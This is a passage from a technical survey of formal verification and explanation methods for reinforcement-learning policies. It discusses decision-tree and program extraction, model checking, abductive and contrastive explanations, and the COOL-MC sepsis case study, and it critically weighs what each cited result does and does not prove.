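No model of the real Atari game was available to prove that the 769-node tree wins, so the test measured how far the observations can change before the tree's decision changes. In the cart example with θ = 0.02 and ω = 0, leaf C applies, and the nearest leaf with a different action is A, at a distance of 0.034. Any smaller change leaves the action the same. For the Atari tree, this calculation took under 2.9 seconds for each of five game states. Reluplex, a neural-network verifier of the time, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of these states for a neural policy, and ran for an hour on the fifth without finishing. That neural policy was different from the tree's teacher, which plays from images, so the test compares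 how hard it is to verify two kinds of policy rather than two versions of the same one.

For cart-pole, a tree with three nodes earned a perfect reward. The solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten time steps and under a linear approximation of the physics.

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, show that a policy can pass a ten-step check and still fail later. They trained 21 new cart-pole trees with VIPER and tried to verify them for 200 steps. They could not prove any of them safe, and they found actual runs that failed for 20 of them. Three of the 21 had a near-perfect average reward, and all three passed a ten-step check. One of these three failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have about one chance in 8,000 of revealing the fault.

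König and colleagues also use such failures to improve trees. Their program finds the first step at which a run can become unsafe and works backwards to earlier states that lead to the failure. The tree then trains further, with half of its practice runs starting from those states, and the program verifies the tree again. These trees learn directly from rewards rather than by imitating a network.

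The method worked well on a task in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. None of the 12 original trees was proved to reach the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. After at most five rounds, 53 of 60 training runs produced a tree with such a proof. But the same procedure without the failure states succeeded in 46 of 60 runs, so much of the gain came from training, checking and keeping the better tree.

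On cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with 85.2 without the failure states. The verifier did not prove any tree safe for all 200 steps, mostly because it ran out of memory. The average reward fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

### Programs and grids

A tree with simple thresholds is a clumsy way to write a formula, so some researchers extract programs instead. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) does this for a simulated racing car. A person first writes a sketch, which fixes the general form of the program but leaves out the numbers and conditions. Here the sketch allowed "if" statements that switch between controllers of a standard engineering type. A search then looks for the program of this form whose actions are closest to a neural policy's. As in VIPER, the program drives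 the car and the network supplies the actions the program should have taken. When this step was left out, the search reached its 12-hour limit without finding a program that could finish a lap.

The resulting rule for the accelerator uses only two of the 29 sensors. If the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, the target engine speed is 0.44; otherwise it is 0.40. The program then computes the acceleration from the current difference between the engine speed and its target, the sum of recent differences, and the latest change in engine speed.

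Verma and colleagues proved that this program accelerates smoothly. If the engine speed changes by less than 0.006 in total over the last six readings, two consecutive outputs differ by less than 0.49. The program is short enough that a reader can check this by hand. Switching targets changes the output by about 0.16, and the permitted changes in engine speed add at most about 0.32, for a total of at most about 0.48.

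They also proved limits on the size of the outputs, but these were much wider than the range the simulator accepts and so of little use. Neither proof shows that the car stays on the track; proving that would require a model of the car.

In *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction*, Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022) divide the state space into a grid of small cells and give each cell one action. To choose the action, they sample five states in the cell, run the network on each, and take the most common action if it appears at least four times. Otherwise they sample again. For continuous actions, they take the average.

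The grid turns the system into a finite model that an ordinary model checker can handle. The properties are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes what always or eventually happens in every run. Where the physics takes a cell to an irregular region, the model includes every cell the region touches. This over-approximation can add runs that the real system cannot produce.

| Task | Property | Cells | Result | Time |
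|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | eventually reaches the top | 1.2 million | proved | 2,691 s |
| Pendulum | always stays within 90° of upright | 728 | proved | 5 s |
| Pendulum | after leaning one way, eventually swings back | 728 | not proved | 6 s |
| Four cars in a row | never collide | 9,721 | proved | 154 s |

Jin and colleagues attribute the one failure to the extra runs in the model. In a fifth test, on a cart with a rotating arm, they stopped after a million cells, which proved the property for only 24 time steps. The result for the car in the valley also covers very little, because the car starts inside a single cell, with a position between −0.5 and −0.4999. In König and colleagues' version of the task, the car can start anywhere from −0.6 to −0.4.

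Jin and colleagues call the extracted policies interpretable. The grid makes a policy checkable by a prover, and each cell is easy to understand, but nobody could read 1.2 million of them.

### Does a proof about the surrogate cover the network?

If a team extracts a tree, proves it safe and then deploys the original network because it performs better, the proof gives no guarantee about the network. Conversely, the fault in Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree did not occur in the network the tree imitated. They point out that they had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults.

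High fidelity doesn't solve this, as the sepsis surrogate showed. Bastani and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which one policy differs from the teacher in a single state and earns no reward, while another differs almost everywhere and earns almost the full reward. Jin and colleagues treat the network as a black box, so their verification time does not depend on it, which they count as an advantage, but their result cannot cover the network either. A cell's action may be wrong for one of the five sampled states, and nobody has checked the states between them.

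Newer methods for extracting rules have the same limit when they measure agreement only on examples. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learn logical rules from a policy's recorded behaviour and propose an "activation rate" to measure how well the rules match the agent's behaviour. This rate can help people judge an explanation, but it does not bound what the agent does in states outside the records.

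Transferring a proof from the surrogate tree to the network also requires a proof that the two policies agree in every state the tree can reach. Agreement in these states is enough because, if both policies start in the same state and choose the same action, they face the same possible next states, and the argument repeats from there. A verifier for the tree already computes a set of boxes that contains all these states. A neural-network verifier could then check, for each box, whether the network ever chooses a different action from the tree.

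Checking that an extracted tree chooses the same actions as the network involves only single steps, but it still requires a verifier that can handle the network, which extraction was supposed to avoid. The check will also often fail, because an ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, while a network's decision boundaries can lie at any angle. The two will tend to disagree in thin regions near the boundaries. A verifier could allow both actions in those regions and try to prove that every resulting run is safe.

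For continuous actions, the equivalent is a limit on the difference between the two outputs. The vehicle from earlier starts between positions 1 and 2, and there is a ditch at −0.5. Suppose the surrogate moves it halfway towards zero at each step, and a verifier proves that the network's move never differs from the surrogate's by more than 0.1. The lowest possible position is then 0.4 after one step, 0.1 after two and −0.05 after three, and it never falls below −0.2. This proves the network safe for any length of time. If the limit is 0.3 instead, the lowest possible position reaches the ditch after four steps, and the proof fails even though the surrogate is still safe.

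Another option is to build a tree that is equivalent to the network by construction. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes an exact transformation of neural controllers into soft decision trees, and tests whether it makes them easier to verify. A proof about such a tree also holds for the network. But an exact tree may need a separate branch for each on-off pattern the network's neurons can produce, so it is not necessarily easier to read or check. According to the same paper, measuring how well an ordinary distilled model approximates a network is an open problem.

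The simplest solution is to deploy the surrogate instead of the network, as Bastani and colleagues intended for their trees. It then doesn't matter whether the tree agrees with the network.

### What it costs to deploy the surrogate

How much performance is lost depends on the task. These are results from Bastani and colleagues (Pong and the running robot) and Verma and colleagues (the racing car):

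| Task | Extracted policy | Network's result | Extracted policy's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong, score out of 21 | tree with 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot, reward | tree with 9,757 nodes | 4,189 | 4,014 |
| Racing car, easier track, lap time | short program | 54.27 s | 61.56 s |
| Racing car, harder track, lap time | short program | 109.66 s | 158.87 s |

On the harder track, the program was 45 per cent slower than the network. But when Verma and colleagues tested both on four new tracks, the program finished all four, while the network crashed every time. The program's restricted form seems to have kept it from overfitting to one track.

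The two trees in the table are hardly readable. A person can follow one path through a tree with 769 nodes and 385 leaves to see why it made a particular decision, but cannot keep the whole policy in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep VIPER trees are not interpretable in one common sense, because people cannot carry out the computations themselves.

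Decision trees that imitate a network can be larger than necessary. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance. Demirović, Schilling and Lukina (2024), in *In Search of Trees*, search for a tree policy directly, without a network to imitate. They note that earlier methods may not guarantee the tree's quality or size.

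Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, made the largest comparison of this kind, with about 40,000 distilled policies. They included linear formulas, decision trees, trees whose tests combine several features, and small neural networks. They rewrote the policies as plain Python programs without shortcuts such as array operations, and measured two things:

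- The time the program takes to compute one action, which stands for the effort of working out a single decision by hand.
- The size of the program in bytes, which stands for the effort of reading the whole policy.

Kohler and colleagues did not test interpretability with people. They argue that their two measures, computing time and size, are reasonable because they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, such as that trees are easier to understand than networks. But the measures can rank policies differently. Trees did better than networks on computing time, while a small network could do better than a tree on size. No type of policy offered the best balance between reward and interpretability on every task. In the game Seaquest, where the policy observes 180 numbers, none of the distilled policies reached the score that counts as solving the game.

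One study tested whether interpretable policies are easier to verify. For each environment, it used 500 random queries to check whether a policy maps any state in a random region of the state space to an action in a random region of the action space. Verification took much less time for policies that scored as more interpretable. However, the study reports times only for small neural networks, and only for queries where the answer was no. It excludes trees because they need different software, which would make the times incomparable.

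The result therefore shows that smaller networks are quicker to verify than larger ones, but not that trees are quicker to verify than networks. The effect of network size is to be expected, since both interpretability measures also depend on size. The random queries also do not represent properties that an engineer would want to prove. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that designing queries to cover all the risks is an open problem.

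Verification can also become easier without the policy becoming easier to read. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024) applies a solver built for tree ensembles, which are policies that combine the outputs of many trees. To understand one decision, a person would have to follow a path through every tree and combine the results.

### What happens between the time steps

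Most of these proofs check the system only at the moments when the policy acts, but a real pole or aircraft keeps moving in between. Schilling and colleagues give the example of a small drone that is inside its safe corridor at every check but briefly leaves it between two of them, which such a proof would miss. Their method computes sets of states that contain the whole motion between one action and the next.

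Deciding whether a system controlled by a decision tree reaches its goal safely is provably hard in general, even when the tree uses simple thresholds and each action just sets the speed and direction of movement. If the system can run for an unlimited time, no algorithm can decide every case. Limiting the time makes the problem PSPACE-complete, and therefore at least as hard as the 3-SAT problems described earlier.

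Trees can also make verification harder, because two almost identical states on opposite sides of a threshold can get opposite actions. The verifier has to split a set of states each time the set crosses a threshold. A typical neural controller gives similar states similar actions, so the set tends to stay together. Schilling and colleagues found that the number of threshold crossings affected the difficulty more than the size of the tree did.

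They nevertheless verified a tree with 177 nodes that flies a simulated drone along a corridor. The paper gives the verification time as 84 seconds in one place and 6.5 minutes in another. Earlier researchers had verified the neural policy that the tree imitates, but they had to divide the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes. This suggests that the tree is much faster to verify, although the two groups used different methods.

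For the cart-pole tree, Schilling and colleagues proved that the pole's angle never exceeds 0.06, however long the system runs. The proof worked because, after some time, every new set of states lay inside sets that the verifier had already covered, so the system could reach no new states. They could not verify a harder version of the task in which the pole starts hanging down.

Even the proof for unlimited time covers only the pole's angle. König and colleagues also count a run as a failure if the cart leaves its track. The three-leaf tree doesn't test the cart's position, so it would not respond if the cart drifted towards the end of the track. A person can see this by reading the tree, but not from the proof.

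## Can a verifier produce an explanation that is guaranteed to be correct?

A verifier can produce a guaranteed explanation for one decision, or a short run of decisions, by a small network. Engineers can therefore prove that a few inputs are enough to determine what the network does, without replacing it with a decision tree. The proof applies to the network itself, so it doesn't rely on a surrogate that might behave differently. But it doesn't show how the network uses those inputs, and for a run of several steps it depends on a model of the environment.

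### Abductive and contrastive explanations

The two kinds of explanation introduced earlier have exact definitions. Let v be the input the policy observed and a = N(v) the action it chose.

- A set of features E is an abductive explanation if, for every input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in E, N(x) = a. Fixing the features in E is enough to fix the action.
- A set of features C is a contrastive explanation if there is some input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside C and N(x) ≠ a. Changing only the features in C can change the action.

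*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) illustrates these definitions with a toy network that has three inputs, each 0 or 1. The same explanations can apply to a vehicle that stops if an emergency switch is on, or if its camera and radar both detect an obstacle. Suppose all three inputs are 1, so the vehicle stops.

One abductive explanation is {switch}, because the vehicle stops whenever the switch is on. Another is {camera, radar}. The set of all three features is also one, but it is useless because fixing every input always fixes the action.

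An explanation is minimal if it stops being an explanation when any one of its features is removed. It is minimum if no other explanation has fewer features. Both {switch} and {camera, radar} are minimal, but only {switch} is minimum.

No single change makes this vehicle drive on. The smallest contrastive explanations are {camera, switch} and {radar, switch}.

### Finding an explanation with a verifier

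A verifier can test a candidate explanation with one query. It fixes the candidate's features at their observed values, lets all the others vary, and searches for an input that leads to a different action. If it proves that no such input exists, the candidate is an abductive explanation. If it finds one, the features that were free to vary form a contrastive explanation.

A greedy algorithm uses this test to find a minimal explanation. It starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time. For the vehicle, it might proceed as follows:

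1. Remove the camera. The vehicle still stops whenever the radar and switch are on, so the camera can go.
2. Remove the radar. The vehicle still stops whenever the switch is on, so the radar can go too.
3. Remove the switch. With nothing fixed, the vehicle can drive on, so the switch has to stay.

The result is {switch}. If the algorithm instead tries to remove the switch first, it succeeds and then has to keep both the camera and the radar. The order of removal therefore determines which minimal explanation the algorithm finds, and that explanation may not be the smallest.

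The greedy algorithm needs only one query per feature, while finding a minimum explanation can take exponentially many. Each query can also be slow, since exact verification is NP-hard. If the verifier runs out of time on a query, the algorithm can keep that feature. The explanation will still be correct, although it may no longer be minimal.

Contrastive explanations offer a shortcut to minimum explanations. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. The contrastive explanations {camera, switch} and {radar, switch} have two minimal hitting sets, {switch} and {camera, radar}, which are exactly the minimal abductive explanations. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations are the minimal contrastive ones.

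This duality holds for any network. If an abductive explanation shared no feature with some contrastive explanation, changing the contrastive features could change the action while the abductive features stayed fixed, which contradicts the definition of an abductive explanation. Conversely, if a set includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, the features outside the set contain no contrastive explanation. Changing those features cannot change the action, so the set is an abductive explanation.

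The duality is useful because small changes often alter a network's output, so small contrastive explanations are easy to find. A solver can then compute their smallest hitting set. That problem is also NP-hard, but it doesn't involve the network, and modern solvers can usually handle it.

### From one decision to a run

A policy's actions affect what it observes next, so the features that explain one step may also explain later ones. Bassan and colleagues model this with a transition relation, which specifies the states that can follow each state and action. For a run with states s₁, …, sₖ and actions a₁, …, aₖ, a k-step explanation is a list of feature sets E₁, …, Eₖ, some of which may be empty. These sets must guarantee that the policy chooses a₁, …, aₖ in every sequence of states that the transition relation allows and that agrees with sᵢ on the features in Eᵢ at each step i.

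Suppose the vehicle's switch cannot change position during a run. At the first step, all three inputs are 1. At the second, the radar has lost the obstacle, but the switch is still on, so the vehicle stops both times. Fixing the switch at the first step also fixes it at the second. The explanation ({switch}, ∅) therefore accounts for both actions with one feature at the first step and none at the second.

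Bassan and colleagues compare four ways of finding such explanations:

1. Unrolling joins k copies of the network into one large network, with the transition relation as constraints between the copies, and explains it as if it made a single decision. This can take exponentially longer as k grows.
2. The independent method explains each step separately and ignores the transition relation. For the vehicle, it gives ({switch}, {switch}), which is correct but has one feature too many.
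3. The incremental method starts with every feature fixed at every step. It removes as many as it can from the first step, then from the second, and so on. The features it keeps at earlier steps already fix the earlier actions, so each query needs only one copy of the network.
4. The reverse method finds contrastive explanations for each step and works backwards to check whether the earlier steps allow them. It then computes the smallest hitting set.

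The vehicle's second step shows how the reverse method works. Turning the switch off at that step would make the vehicle drive on, but the switch cannot be off then if it was on at the first step. The method therefore adds the switch at the first step to the set. With the switch off at both steps, the camera and radar make the vehicle stop at the first step, and it drives on at the second. The addition would be unnecessary if the switch could change freely between steps, and the method would discard the candidate if the switch could never be off at the second step.

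Bassan and colleagues state that the incremental method always gives a minimal explanation, but their definition allows exceptions. If the method removes the switch from the vehicle's first step, it keeps the camera and radar at that step and the switch at the second step. The switch at the second step would be enough alone, because it cannot change position and so must have been on at the first step as well. The longer explanation is still correct, but it is not minimal because the incremental method never uses a later state to rule out an earlier one.

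### What the experiments found

Bassan and colleagues tested the methods on two navigation tasks, using the Marabou verifier. In GridWorld, an agent moves to a target on a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles. The agent's eight inputs are its own two coordinates, the target's two coordinates, and an obstacle reading for each direction. The other task uses TurtleBot, a wheeled robot whose nine inputs are seven laser distance readings and the angle and distance to the target.

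They recorded 100 runs of each task, from 6 to 14 steps long in GridWorld and from 6 to 8 in TurtleBot. They then explained the first step of each run, the first two steps, and so on up to the whole run. This gave 931 GridWorld cases and 647 TurtleBot cases, with a time limit of three hours per step. These are the GridWorld results, with averages that include only the cases each method solved:

| Type of explanation | Method | Average time | Average number of features | Cases solved |
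|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | unrolling | 304 s | 33 | 98% |
| Minimal | independent | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% |
| Minimal | incremental | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |
| Minimum | unrolling | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% |
| Minimum | independent | 4 s | 35 | 98.3% |
| Minimum | incremental | 1,396 s | 7 | 17.9% |
| Minimum | reverse | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

The independent method's explanations in the "minimum" rows are minimum for each step but not for the whole run, so they have about five times as many features as the reverse method's. Using the transition relation makes explanations shorter. For one eight-step run, the minimum explanation has five of the 64 input values: part of the agent's location information at the first step and one sensor reading at the sixth.

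The difference between the averages of 14 features for unrolling and 7 for the reverse method is harder to interpret. All minimum explanations of the same run have the same number of features, so the two methods should return the same number whenever both finish. The averages cover different cases, which may account for some of the difference. But unrolling returned one explanation with 32 features, while the reverse method never returned more than 16. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the 32-feature case was among the 0.3 per cent that the reverse method did not solve.

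On TurtleBot, the incremental method had a much smaller advantage for minimal explanations, taking 764 seconds compared with 1,084 for unrolling. The reverse method again did best on minimum explanations, solving 96.8 per cent of cases compared with 27.1 per cent for unrolling.

The GridWorld policy has only two layers of 8 neurons, and the TurtleBot policy has two layers of 32. Both are smaller than any controller in the ARCH-COMP results given earlier. Bassan and colleagues name larger systems as the main direction for future work.

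### Do heuristic explanations pass the same test?

Bassan and colleagues also tested two popular methods that score features without a verifier. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input, and SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the features. For each run, each method could choose as many features as the formal explanation contained. The researchers then checked whether the chosen features included at least one from every contrastive explanation.

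The features chosen by LIME and SHAP rarely passed the check. For single decisions, LIME's features passed in 15 per cent of GridWorld cases and 20 per cent of TurtleBot cases, and SHAP's passed in 2 and 23 per cent respectively. For runs of two or more steps, neither method's features passed in more than 2.1 per cent of cases at any length.

This test is demanding because a set that is one feature short counts as a failure. Every GridWorld explanation had at least five features, and there are 56 ways to choose five features out of eight. If only one of these sets is an explanation, a random choice would be right about 2 per cent of the time, which is also SHAP's success rate. The highest-scoring features therefore usually do not determine the decision. The scores may still be valid measures of influence, since neither LIME nor SHAP aims to find sufficient sets.

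Formal explanations also exclude irrelevant inputs. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) proves that, for networks whose neurons communicate in on-off pulses, an abductive explanation of an output can contain only inputs with a non-zero connection to the hidden layer. SHAP does not guarantee this.

### Guarantees from later methods

The exact search by Elashkin and Grumberg needs no verifier, because it queries the policy in every state it visits. For the vehicle, it would start with all three inputs on and find a region of five states in which the vehicle stops. Four have the switch on, and the fifth has the switch off but the camera and radar on. The nearest states in which the vehicle keeps driving are two changes away from the starting state, and those changes match the two contrastive explanations.

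The region and the nearest changes are both guaranteed to be exact, but which changes count as nearest depends on how the user describes the state. For example, a different destination for the taxi's passenger counts as one change, while moving the taxi three squares counts as three.

A bad decision can hold over a larger region than a correct one. In the state where a trained taxi policy picks up its passenger, an untrained policy drove into a wall, and that decision held in nine states, compared with three for the correct one. The search takes longer as the region grows. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter version that stops once it has found the nearest changes, so the region it finds may be incomplete.

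Some changes of action are much more dangerous than others. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign, which is worse than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. The paper's method, ViTaX, lets the user name one dangerous alternative and ranks the features by how strongly a small change in each would affect that alternative's score. It then looks for the largest group of top-ranked features that can all change by up to a chosen amount ε without the alternative's score reaching that of the original class.

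A binary search keeps the number of queries low. In an example with 16 features, the verifier tests the top 16 and then the top 8, and both groups are too large. It then proves the guarantee for the top 4, fails to prove it for the top 6, and proves it for the top 5, so the largest group that works is the top 5.

ViTaX also highlights a set of features, but its guarantee is almost the reverse of an abductive explanation's. An abductive explanation's guarantee holds when the highlighted features stay fixed and the others vary, while ViTaX's holds when the highlighted features vary slightly and the others stay fixed. On images of handwritten digits, ViTaX highlighted about 121 of 784 pixels on average, so its guarantee applies only if the other 663 or so stay exactly as they are. The guarantee also rules out only a switch to the named alternative class, so the network could still switch to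 a third class.

Wang and colleagues confirmed experimentally that the highlighted pixels are not sufficient. They kept these pixels fixed and replaced the rest with pixels from images of the dangerous class. The traffic-sign network switched to that class in 30 per cent of trials, and the digit network in 3 per cent.

A smaller set may not be a better explanation, although Wang and colleagues treat it as one. ViTaX returns the largest group it can prove safe, so a small set may mean that the network is fragile, that ε is large, or that the verifier's bounds are loose. On one small network, an exact verifier certified about 130 pixels on average and an approximate one about 111. A simpler reading is that the approximate verifier certified fewer pixels because its bounds are looser, although Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller set may be more critical to the decision.

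ViTaX is fast for a formal method, taking 12 seconds per digit compared with 700 for VeriX, an earlier method that looks for sufficient features. It also produced explanations for networks with up to about 694,000 parameters in under 70 seconds. But these runs used a solver called CP-Star, for which Wang and colleagues cite a paper on probabilistic robustness analysis. If the solver's bounds hold only with some probability, the explanations are also correct only with some probability.

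The tests covered image classifiers and a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, not reinforcement-learning policies. But a policy that scores a few possible actions has the same form as a classifier, so an engineer could ask how close the policy came to accelerating when it chose to brake.

*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026), the newest work, returns to whole systems. It defines sufficient reasons (another name for abductive explanations) and contrastive explanations for systems with specifications in temporal logic. It also introduces more general, symbolic versions of both and demonstrates them with a prototype. This would connect explanations to the properties that engineers verify, whereas Bassan and colleagues explain only why a policy chose a particular sequence of actions.

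### What the guarantee is worth

An abductive explanation applies to every input that has the same values for the fixed features, not only to the input it explains. The vehicle will stop whenever its switch is on, whatever its other sensors detect. For continuous features, though, the values must match exactly. An explanation that fixes a distance reading at 0.43 guarantees nothing about a reading of 0.44, so it no longer applies if sensor noise changes the reading slightly.

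The free features may also take values that could never occur together. An abductive explanation is still correct in this case, because an action that stays the same for all combinations of values also stays the same for those that can occur. It may, however, be longer than necessary. A contrastive explanation is less reliable, because the input that changes the action may be impossible.

Of the two car policies described earlier, one calculates the time to collision from distance and speed, and the other reads it from a separate input. If the inputs can vary independently, the first policy's explanation is {distance, speed} and the second's is {time to collision}. If an engineer rules out impossible inputs by allowing only those in which the time equals distance divided by speed, both sets explain both policies, because each set determines the time. This constraint gives a more accurate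 picture of how the car will behave in use, but it hides which inputs each policy reads.

For runs, the guarantee also depends on the transition relation. Explanations can be wrong if the relation omits a transition that can happen, while allowing transitions that cannot happen can make them longer but not wrong. If the vehicle's switch can slip during a run, ({switch}, ∅) no longer explains its actions, because the vehicle may drive on at the second step. The TurtleBot experiments assume that each turn is exactly 30 degrees, so that every distance reading shifts by one place, but this assumption fails if a real robot turns by 28 degrees.

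The transition relation also has no probabilities, so it can show that a policy must choose certain actions, but not why a patient under the sepsis policy survives with probability 0.86. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes a method by Kobialka and colleagues that explains policies in MDPs by changing actions instead of inputs. The method computes the smallest changes to a policy that would make it likely to reach desirable states.

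Such an answer could still be wrong if the transition probabilities are wrong. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) therefore considers a range of possible transition models. It looks for a policy that changes as few actions as possible and still guarantees a chosen expected return under every model in the range. The method does not yet handle hidden factors that influenced both the actions and the outcomes in the recorded data. In medical records, for example, doctors may have chosen treatments based on symptoms that nobody wrote down.

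A more basic limit is that a sufficient explanation reveals little about how a network reaches its decisions. The vehicle's decision to stop has two minimal explanations, and neither is more correct than the other. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways have the same explanations. An explanation can even cite something later than the action it explains. If the switch cannot move, its position at the second step is enough to "explain" the action at the first, although it cannot have caused that action.

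Formal explanations can nevertheless reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for. For example, in a simplified version of CoinRun, the policy might observe the positions of the coin and the wall as numbers. If the agent has learned to run to the wall, its explanation will contain the wall's position but not the coin's, because the verifier checks every possible position of the coin. But if an engineer restricts the verifier to states from the training levels, where the coin is always next to the wall, fixing the position of either one also fixes the other. The verifier could then return the coin's position as a correct explanation, even though the agent ignores the coin.

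## What is gained when a model checker is given explanations?

A model checker can compute how likely a patient is to survive under a policy, but it can't identify which measurements the policy responds to. Explanation methods can rank those measurements, though they don't show how often the ranking applies when the policy is used. The program COOL-MC combines the two by attaching explanation results to the states of the induced Markov chain. Saulières suggests that research on explainable reinforcement learning could make more use of model checking to analyse in detail what an agent has learned.

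Combining model checking with explanations has exposed suspicious behavior in policies, including one that achieved the best possible score. But the model checker's guarantee does not cover the explanation. If an explanation method wrongly marks a feature as important, the model checker will still compute exactly how often patients reach a wrongly marked state. The most convincing results come from experiments in which researchers change what a policy observes and then recompute the probability of failure.

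### Adding labels to the chain

As COOL-MC builds the induced chain, it can label each state it adds. PCTL queries can then refer to these labels, which come from three sources:

- The features of the state. For example, Gross labels a patient's state "high_sofa" if the SOFA score, a measure of organ dysfunction, is in the top quarter.
- The policy's action. The label "fl4_vp0" marks states where the policy gives the maximum dose of fluids and no vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.
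- An explanation method. The label "imp_input_4hourly" marks states where the most important feature for the policy's choice is the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours.

The labels for features and actions, unlike explanation labels, are exact descriptions of the model and the policy.

Labels let users ask specific questions, such as how likely the policy is to withhold vasopressors at some point from a patient with low blood pressure. Another study by Gross, also titled *COOL-MC* (2026), applies the method to stocks of blood platelets, where labels can help check whether a policy consistently chooses certain order sizes before it reaches an undesirable state.

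Leaving out states that the policy never reaches saves memory, but it doesn't always save time, because the program has to run the network in every state it adds. In their earlier tests on the game Crazy Climber, Gross and Spieker needed 1,313 seconds to build and check the chain for a stochastic policy. Building and checking the full model without any policy took 0.4 seconds, but this shows only what the best and worst possible policies could do.

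### Removing a feature and checking again

Feature pruning measures a feature's importance by how much removing it changes a verified probability. The program deletes all the connections from one input to the rest of the network, rebuilds the chain with the altered policy and runs the same query again.

Suppose the policy in the four-state sepsis example observes the previous dose and the blood pressure, which both equal 1 in every state. The policy computes 0.5 × dose + 0.2 × pressure − 0.4 and picks a0 if the result is positive.

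| Policy | Result in state 0 | Action | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | a0 | 0.86 |
| Dose pruned | −0.2 | a1 | 0.32 |
| Pressure pruned | 0.1 | a0 | 0.86 |

The dose therefore has an importance of 0.54, and the pressure has none. This measure is more useful than the brightness of a saliency map because it shows how much survival depends on each input.

But the policy in this example cannot be adjusting treatment to the dose, because the dose never varies. The input acts as a constant, and removing it disrupts the network's computation. Deleting an input's connections has the same effect as setting that input to zero in every state, and the network may never have trained on such observations.

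Permutation importance, the shuffling method mentioned earlier, would give the dose a score of zero here because shuffling identical values changes nothing. It leaves the network intact and can produce a separate ranking for each state, so Gross uses it for labels.

### The sepsis study

Gross's main example is ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark based on about 17,000 patient records. Its makers grouped the records into clusters of similar patients, and each cluster became a state described by its average values for 47 features, such as age, blood pressure and the previous fluid dose. One of the 717 states is an artificial starting point that distributes patients among the others. The 25 actions combine five levels of fluids with five levels of vasopressors.

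Before training a policy, Gross used Storm to compute limits that apply to every possible policy in the model. Survival probability lies between 0.633 and 0.8751. At least 44 per cent of patients reach a state with a high SOFA score whatever the treatment, and at most 47 per cent can survive without ever reaching one. These results depend on feature labels but not on any explanation method.

Storm also produced a policy that achieves the maximum, and Gross trained a network with four layers of 512 neurons to imitate it. The network then trained for another 25,000 episodes with a shield that replaced any suboptimal action with an optimal one. Its final survival probability was 0.8751, equal to the maximum. This result is exact for the model, but it mostly confirms that the imitation worked, because the model checker had already solved the problem.

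The induced chain still has all 717 states, but only 35,045 transitions compared with 112,821 in the full model. Action labels show what the policy does:

- It gives no treatment in 32.4 per cent of states, and 21.6 per cent of patients survive without ever being in a state where it gives any.
- It gives the maximum dose of fluids without vasopressors at some point to 54 per cent of patients.
- It gives the maximum dose of both at some point to about 10 per cent.

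Average reward would not reveal any of this.

Gross then looked at what drives these choices. Pruning the previous fluid dose reduced survival more than pruning any other feature. Permutation importance ranked the same feature first in 93.4 per cent of states. The query P=?(◇ imp_input_4hourly) returned 1.0, meaning every patient reaches a state where this feature ranks first.

### Has the policy learned a dosing habit?

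Gross suggests that the policy may have learned a simple habit of continuing or adjusting the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Later, the paper presents this as a finding, stating that the policy "has learned an autoregressive dosing heuristic". Such a policy could fail where past doses relate to patients' conditions differently than in the training data. The evidence shows that the network is sensitive to the last dose, but it doesn't establish that the policy learned this habit.

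The query result of 1.0 shows only that each run meets the label at least once, which adds almost nothing to the figure of 93.4 per cent. If a label is spread at random over 93.4 per cent of states, a run through three states has a 99.97 per cent chance of meeting it. If the starting state carries the label, the result is 1 whatever happens afterwards.

A more informative query would be P=?(◇ ¬imp_input_4hourly), the probability that a patient ever reaches one of the 47 or so states where another feature ranks first. Patients might rarely reach those states, or most of the sickest patients might pass through them.

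The ranking also doesn't show how far the top feature is ahead of the others. If shuffling the dose changed the action in 30 per cent of trials and shuffling any one of the other 46 features changed it in 25 per cent, the dose would rank first, but the policy would still depend heavily on the patient's condition.

Pruning has the problem described above. If the dose is recorded in millilitres, pruning it makes every patient appear to have received no fluid in the last four hours, even if the other features are those of a heavily treated patient. If Gross rescaled the features before training, zero may instead stand for an average dose. Either way, survival may fall because the observations are unrealistic rather than because the network relied on past doses.

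Another possible explanation for the sensitivity to the dose is that the network uses the dose as a label to recognise the state and recall the right action for it. Each state always has the same 47 values, so a dose averaged over a cluster of patients, such as 310 millilitres, may be unique to that cluster.

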